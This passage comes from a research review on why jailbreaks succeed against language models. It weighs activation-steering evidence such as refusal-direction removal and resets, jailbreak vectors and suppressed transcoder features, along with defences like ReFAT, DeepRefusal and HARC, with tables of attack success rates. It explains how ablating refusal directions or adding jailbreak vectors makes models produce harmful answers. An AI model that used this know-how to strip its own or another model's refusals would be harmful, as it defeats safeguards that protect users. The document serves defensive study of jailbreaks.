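| Plain harmful request | 0.8 | 0.6 | 1.4 | Refuses |
| Researcher removes A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 | Complies |
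| Researcher removes B | 0.8 | 0 | 0.8 | Complies |
| First jailbreak | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.9 | Complies |
| Second jailbreak | 0.5 | 0.6 | 1.1 | Refuses |
| Third jailbreak | 0.5 | 0.4 | 0.9 | Complies |

Removing either A or B is enough to make this model comply. Yet the first jailbreak succeeds without changing A. The second and third jailbreaks reduce A by the same amount, but only the third succeeds, so measuring A alone would not distinguish them. A study that measured only A could correctly show that successful jailbreaks usually lower it and that removing it prevents refusal, but these findings would not explain why the first jailbreak succeeds.

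Yu and colleagues make the stronger claim that adversarial attacks all work by removing the refusal direction from the model's activations. They found that the attacks' average shifts align with that direction, but this isn't enough to support the claim, even together with Arditi and colleagues' result. An attack could weaken the activations along that direction and still succeed mainly through some other change.

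Kumar and Ahuja (2026), in *Minimal, Local, Causal Explanations for Jailbreak Success in Large Language Models*, object to looking for one explanation of all jailbreaks. They argue that different jailbreaks may strengthen or weaken different concepts inside a model, and that a strategy that works for requests about violence may not work for requests about cyberattacks. They think researchers should ask which changes made a specific prompt succeed. To test whether the shift toward the harmless region was one of those changes, researchers need to reverse it while leaving the jailbreak prompt in place, and see whether the model refuses again.

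## Does undoing or blocking the shift restore refusal?

If a jailbreak works because it shifts a request's activations toward those of harmless prompts, reversing that shift during a successful jailbreak should restore refusal more often than an equally large change in a random direction. The random change is a necessary control because any large enough disturbance can stop a model from writing a coherent harmful answer.

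A good test also returns a signal to the value it had without the jailbreak and goes no further. Adding a refusal direction can make a model refuse a question about yoga, so a strong enough push toward refusal will probably stop a jailbreak whatever made it work. In the hypothetical model that refuses when signals A and B add up to more than 1, one jailbreak succeeded by lowering only B, which left a sum of 0.9. Raising A from 0.8 to 1.0 would make the model refuse again, although the jailbreak never changed A. Setting A to its original value of 0.8 would do nothing, which correctly shows that A wasn't responsible.

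### Subtracting everything the wrapper changed

Ball and colleagues ran a broad version of this test. They took the average change in activation for each type of jailbreak and scaled these "jailbreak vectors" to the same length. They then subtracted one vector at a time, at every token, while the model ran on jailbreak prompts that had previously succeeded. They tested each vector on 20 prompts from every type of jailbreak, so most of the prompts came from types other than the vector's own.

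They also added the vectors while the model processed harmful questions that it would otherwise have refused. The table gives the share of harmful answers, with the range across jailbreak vectors.

| Model | Jailbreak vector subtracted | Random vector subtracted | Jailbreak vector added | Random vector added |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 13B | 0–13% | 66% | 34–83% | 3% |
| Vicuna 7B | 0–14% | 57% | 43–89% | 19% |
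| Qwen1.5 14B | 0–0.4% | 61% | 27–93% | 0% |
| MPT 7B | 0–11% | 71% | 41–69% | 19% |

All the prompts in the second and third columns had succeeded before the subtraction. Subtracting the random vector stopped 29% to 43% of them, so the control is necessary. The true difference between the jailbreak and random vectors is probably larger than these figures indicate, because most jailbreak vectors led to a direct refusal, while the random vector sometimes only made the answer incoherent. On Qwen, for example, it reduced one persona prompt's success rate to 30% by making the model produce sentence fragments.

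Vectors from one kind of jailbreak also worked against very different kinds. The GCG vector, which comes from gibberish suffixes, stopped every prompt in the test on all three models where Ball and colleagues used it, including the persona and fiction prompts. GCG suffixes don't contain a persona, so the vector can't have worked by cancelling one, and something that the jailbreaks share must be involved.

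But each jailbreak vector contains everything the wrapper changed on average, so we can't tell from these results whether the part along the harmful–harmless axis restored refusal.

A random vector is also a weak control, because most random directions have little to do with anything the model computes. A stricter control would use the average change from a wrapper that looks like a jailbreak but doesn't work as one. The 25 jailbreak types include some candidates. For example, one wrapper forbids the usual wording of a refusal, and a near-copy explicitly permits it. If subtracting the near-copy's vector restored refusal much less often than subtracting the original's, length and format would be very unlikely to explain the effect.

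The results for adding vectors give another reason for caution. On Qwen, "poems" prompts succeeded only 30% of the time, but adding the "poems" vector to plain requests produced harmful answers 84% of the time. The vector evidently has a stronger effect than the prompts, perhaps because it acts on every token, including those of the answer. Subtracting it may likewise push the model further toward refusal than the jailbreak had pushed it away, like raising A to 1.0 in the example. Subtracting the vector during harmless requests would help to check this. If the model began refusing those too, the subtraction would be a general trigger for refusal.

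### Resetting a single direction

Yu and colleagues came closer to undoing only the shift along the axis. They took the successful prompts from their four attacks and changed only the activation's component along the refusal direction:

$$h' = h - \hat r\hat r^\top h + \bar r_{\text{plain}}$$

Here $h$ is the activation for the jailbreak prompt, $\hat r$ is the unit vector along the harmful-minus-harmless difference, and $\bar r_{\text{plain}}$ is the average component along $\hat r$ for harmful requests without the attack. The first two terms remove the jailbreak prompt's component along $\hat r$, and the last term replaces it with that average. The part of the activation at right angles to $\hat r$ stays the same as in the jailbreak prompt.

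Yu and colleagues report that this reset "effectively disables all attacks" on all three of their models, but they show the success rates only in a chart. The reset is a much more specific test than subtracting a jailbreak vector, because it leaves the wrapper's effects in other directions unchanged. It also returns the signal to roughly its original level, which a good test should do, although the average it uses will be too high for some requests and too low for others.

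The reset doesn't seem to damage the models, but it isn't certain that the reported scores describe it. On MT-Bench, a test of open-ended answers scored out of 10, Llama's score fell from 7.24 to 7.07 and Gemma's rose from 6.60 to 6.74. The table labels these rows with the abbreviation for removing the direction, which is the opposite intervention. If the scores do describe the reset, they are surprising, because we might expect a model with its refusal signal fixed at the level of harmful requests to refuse ordinary questions too. If the models still answered them, then a high value along this direction wasn't enough to cause refusal by itself, and the jailbreak prompts must still have contained other signs of harm. That would be good evidence against the worry that the reset simply forces a refusal.

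Yu and colleagues don't report results for the same reset along a random direction. That reset would probably have little effect because it would change the activation much less, so a random change of the same size is a more useful comparison.

A larger problem is that the refusal direction may weaken late in the process. Arditi and colleagues found that one GCG-style suffix drew attention away from the harmful request, after which activation along the refusal direction fell. Resetting that activation would then restore refusal even though the jailbreak began by changing attention. The reset can show that an attack has to weaken this direction to succeed, but not what caused it to weaken. It also doesn't show that the model had represented the request as harmless, since the direction may mostly encode the decision to refuse.

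### Restoring and removing single features

Swain and Dutta (2026), in *Don't Judge an LLM Only by Its Activations*, looked for smaller components that jailbreaks switch off. They used transcoders, which are similar to sparse autoencoders but split the computation of a layer's MLP into features, rather than an activation. About 99% of these features are inactive on any given prompt. They point out that a feature can be inactive because nothing in the prompt would activate it, or because other active features inhibit it. They call the inhibited features "suppressed".

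The researchers selected 50 candidate safety features in each of five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters. Between 78% and 100% of the candidates turned at least one refusal into a harmful answer when set to zero. The most influential feature, in Gemma 3 4B, did this for 82.5% of the refusals tested. When PAIR rewrote refused requests into successful jailbreaks, the inhibition reaching many of these features rose and their activity fell, by as much as 80% in one case.

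Swain and Dutta then left refused prompts unchanged and multiplied the activity of the features that inhibit a safety feature. At eight times the normal level, the safety feature's activity fell by 42% on average, and 29% of the refusals became harmful answers. Doing the same to random active features in the same layers reduced the safety feature's activity by 6% and changed 5% of the refusals. This is evidence that suppression can cause compliance, although the amplified features may also have inhibited many other safety features.

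Swain and Dutta took successful jailbreak prompts and set one safety feature back to its value on the original refused request. The model refused again in only 27 of 182 cases (14.8%). Weakening the features that inhibited the safety feature didn't reliably restore refusal either. Swain and Dutta give reversal rates only for Gemma 2 2B, a base model without instruction training, while the hypothesis is mainly about models that have it.

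They conclude that refusal depends on many features together, so losing one can be enough to prevent a refusal that restoring one can't bring back. The two-signal model shows the same pattern if a jailbreak lowers A to 0.2 and B to 0.1. Restoring only A to 0.8 gives a sum of 0.9, and restoring only B to 0.6 gives 0.8, so the model complies either way, even though both signals contributed. Restoring both gives 1.4, and the model refuses.

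However, many of the reversal tests had little suppression to undo. Only three of the ten features tested became less active, on average across the prompts, under the jailbreak. Setting those three back restored refusal in 10%, 20% and 25% of cases. The other seven were unchanged or became more active. One of them had the highest reversal rate, 30%, but the jailbreak had raised its average activity from 1.3 to 24.3, so restoring its original value meant turning it down. Swain and Dutta note that some of these features act while the model writes its answer, which measurements on the prompt would miss. Even so, the 14.8% figure is a poor estimate of how often restoring a suppressed feature works. There is also no baseline for how often setting a random feature to a new value would restore refusal.

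These results needn't conflict with the success of Yu and colleagues' reset. Many features can each contribute a little along a direction, and resetting the direction restores their total at once. On Gemma 2 2B, the candidate features' outputs had an average cosine similarity of only 0.033 with the refusal direction, compared with −0.003 for random features, so restoring one of them would probably move the activation very little along that direction. A natural next experiment would restore all the suppressed features together, then remove them from the set one by one until the model complies.

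Wagle and colleagues tried 30 jailbreak attacks on Llama 2 7B, and four succeeded. To try to reverse each of those four, they set to zero the three features whose activity had increased most compared with a harmless prompt, then checked the answer for refusal language. None of the four answers became a refusal.

Four cases are too few to show that this kind of intervention doesn't work. An intervention that restored refusal half the time would fail in all four cases about 6% of the time, and the data are compatible with any true success rate up to about 53% at the 95% level. The three features also accounted for only about 15% of the activity the attack added, and they came from the model's early layers.

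Wagle and colleagues attribute the failures to redundancy, with other features taking over from the ones they removed. They also acknowledge that a very active feature may have little effect on the output, so they may have removed the wrong ones. Either way, the experiment doesn't test whether the shift toward harmless prompts causes compliance, because they never restored a signal the jailbreak had weakened.

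### Training a model to withstand the shift

Some defences train the model to refuse despite the shift. In refusal feature adversarial training (ReFAT), Yu and colleagues fine-tuned models to refuse harmful requests while removing the refusal direction from the activations on about half of the training steps. Because fine-tuning changes the activation space, they recomputed the direction every four steps from 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests. At test time, the model runs without any changes to its activations.

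Their comparison includes ordinary refusal training on the same data, which shows how much the removal itself adds. It also includes CAT (continuous adversarial training), a method from other researchers that alters the input tokens' vectors to make harmful answers as likely as possible, without targeting the refusal direction. The table gives attack success rates, and "direction removed" means the researchers removed the refusal direction at test time.

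| Model and attack | Original | Refusal training | ReFAT | CAT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B, GCG | 27.1% | 28.3% | 13.3% | 11.8% |
| Llama 3 8B, PAIR | 29.9% | 29.1% | 11.5% | 16.1% |
| Llama 3 8B, direction removed | 53.3% | 50.8% | 10.4% | 36.5% |
| Mistral 7B, GCG | 63.5% | 57.5% | 16.6% | 19.9% |
| Mistral 7B, PAIR | 69.7% | 43.4% | 21.8% | 45.7% |
| Mistral 7B, direction removed | 85.6% | 70.0% | 21.1% | 67.2% |
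| Gemma 7B, GCG | 61.4% | 54.7% | 11.6% | 14.9% |
| Gemma 7B, PAIR | 38.4% | 29.5% | 8.8% | 14.8% |
| Gemma 7B, direction removed | 92.8% | 44.2% | 18.8% | 64.4% |

Ordinary refusal training barely reduced GCG's success rate, while ReFAT at least halved it on every model. ReFAT didn't make the models much more likely to refuse in general. Llama's compliance rate on XSTest went from 97.2% to 97.6%, though Mistral's fell from 92.4% to 88.4%. Training models to refuse without the refusal direction therefore helps against real jailbreak prompts, as we'd expect if those prompts work partly by weakening that direction.

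The CAT results weaken this inference. After CAT, Gemma still gave harmful answers 64.4% of the time when the researchers removed the refusal direction, but GCG succeeded only 14.9% of the time. So a model can resist GCG while still depending heavily on the direction to refuse. CAT may have made it harder for a suffix to weaken the direction, or it may have blocked some other effect of the suffix. Measuring how far GCG prompts still move along the direction after CAT would help distinguish these explanations.

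ReFAT's remaining failures also suggest that some attacks do something other than cause this shift. On Gemma, handwritten templates succeeded 9.9% of the time after either refusal training or ReFAT, so training with the direction removed gave no extra protection against them. Some of the GCG prompts that still worked on Llama got the model to answer in Italian or in slang. Yu and colleagues compute the direction from ordinary instructions and suspect that it doesn't fully cover such language, so they recommend more varied anchor prompts.

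In *Beyond Surface Alignment*, Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025) used a similar method, DeepRefusal, which removes the direction at random layers and tokens during training. They found that a direction recomputed during training was too unstable, so they chose one before training and kept it fixed. They report that DeepRefusal reduced attack success by about 95% across four model families and six kinds of attack.

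In part of DeepRefusal's training, Xie and colleagues also start the model's reply with 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer and train the model to return to a refusal. This could protect against jailbreaks that get past the opening of the reply, regardless of what happens to the refusal direction. The 95% figure is for both methods together, so we can't use it to determine how much the random removal contributed.

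### Training that blocks the shift

ReFAT and DeepRefusal prepare a model to refuse after the direction has weakened. HARC instead tries to keep the signals from weakening at all. Chua and colleagues measure how closely an activation aligns with the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token, $p_{\text{harm}}$, and with the refusal direction at the last template token, $p_{\text{ref}}$. For harmful prompts, the training penalises any shortfall from a target $m$:

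$$L = \max(0,\,m-p_{\text{harm}})+\max(0,\,m-p_{\text{ref}})$$

If both alignments reach $m$, the penalty is zero. For harmless prompts, the penalty applies to any positive alignment. A similar pair of penalties covers the first 32 tokens of the answer, so harm that only becomes apparent there can still trigger a refusal.

HARC reduced the average attack success rate by about 79% on both Llama 3.1 8B (a factor of 4.67) and Qwen2.5 7B (a factor of 4.75). Chua and colleagues also found that, after training, DAN and PAIR prompts on Llama lay in the region of plain harmful requests, whereas before training each type had activated only one of the two directions. This shows that the jailbreaks stopped producing their usual shift in the same model that had become more resistant to them.

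HARC's results don't establish that blocking the shift made the model resist jailbreaks. HARC also trains the model on examples of refusals, which could make it refuse more jailbreaks and so change where their activations lie. To separate these explanations, one could train another model to refuse the same share of jailbreaks without the alignment penalties. If its activations for jailbreak prompts also moved into the harmful region, we could infer little from their position about what made the HARC model refuse.

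### What a successful defence proves

A defence can work without acting on the original cause of the jailbreak, so its success doesn't show what that cause was. Fine-tuning, for example, may give a model a route to refusal that the original model never had. ReFAT almost has to do this, since it trains the model to refuse when its usual refusal signal is missing.

Training also changes the model, so the trained model's resistance is evidence about which changes are enough to prevent compliance after training. Claim 3 is about why the original model complied, and an intervention on that model, such as Yu and colleagues' reset, gives much more direct evidence about that.

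Training results are most informative when they differ between attacks. If ReFAT fully protected a model against removal of the refusal direction but did nothing against a particular jailbreak, that jailbreak would have to work by some other means. The results for handwritten templates on Gemma come closest to this pattern, but ReFAT's protection there was incomplete, and removing the direction still succeeded 18.8% of the time. If ReFAT did stop a jailbreak, that wouldn't show that the jailbreak worked through the refusal direction, because a jailbreak could stop working for many reasons.

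### Transplanting each part of the shift

A more decisive experiment would divide a jailbreak's effect into the part along the axis and everything else, then test each part alone. Take a request that a model refuses when asked plainly and answers when a jailbreak wraps it. Record the activation in both runs at the same layer and at the last template token, which both prompts share. If $\hat u$ is the unit vector from the harmful anchors toward the harmless ones, the change splits into two parts:

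$$\Delta = h_{\text{jailbreak}}-h_{\text{plain}},\qquad \Delta_{\text{on}} = (\hat u^\top\Delta)\,\hat u,\qquad \Delta_{\text{off}} = \Delta-\Delta_{\text{on}}$$

The researcher first adds all of $\Delta$ to the plain run. If the model still refuses, the jailbreak must depend on other tokens or layers, and dividing the change at this point would reveal nothing. If the model complies, the researcher repeats the run with only $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ and then with only $\Delta_{\text{off}}$. The possible explanations predict different results:

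| What produces compliance | Only the on-axis part added | Only the remainder added |
|---|---|---|
| The on-axis part | Complies | Refuses |
| The remainder | Refuses | Complies |
| Both parts together | Refuses | Refuses |
| Either part alone | Complies | Complies |

Real results would be rates over many requests, so the comparison would be how much of the full change's compliance each part reproduces.

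The same test can run in reverse. Subtracting $\Delta_{\text{on}}$ from the jailbreak run gives exactly the same activation as adding $\Delta_{\text{off}}$ to the plain run:

$$h_{\text{jailbreak}}-\Delta_{\text{on}} = h_{\text{plain}}+\Delta_{\text{off}}$$

The two runs still differ in their other tokens, which later layers can attend to. If the model refused in one run and complied in the other, the cause would have to lie outside the activation that the researcher changed.

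The comparison could be misleading because the remainder will usually be much longer than the on-axis part, and it might change the model's answer just by being a bigger disturbance. If $\Delta$ has a cosine of 0.3 with the axis, for example, the remainder is more than three times as long as the on-axis part. Each part therefore needs its own control, a random vector of the same length.

The remainder could also recreate the on-axis shift in later layers. Wollschläger and colleagues found that removing one refusal direction can weaken an orthogonal one in later layers. To test the remainder alone, the researcher would also have to hold the on-axis component at its plain value in every later layer.

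If undoing or blocking the shift at the last template token restores refusal, that might show only that the jailbreak works by weakening the signal to refuse. Testing for a change in perceived harm requires the harmfulness direction at the last instruction token. That token has to be the same word with and without the jailbreak, so the test can use wrappers that come before the request but not suffixes.

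None of the experiments above fills in both columns of the table for the same prompts. Yu and colleagues' reset is close to the reverse test, since it keeps the remainder of a successful jailbreak's effect and returns the on-axis part to its average value for plain prompts. The models then mostly refused, which is evidence that the remainder isn't enough by itself to make them comply. This leaves open whether the on-axis part is enough by itself or both parts are needed.

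Arditi and colleagues' subtraction resembles the other column because it moves plain requests only along the axis and usually makes the model comply. But it probably moves them further than a typical jailbreak does. The evidence lacks a test of whether the model still refuses a plain request when it is moved along the axis only as far as its own jailbreak moved it.
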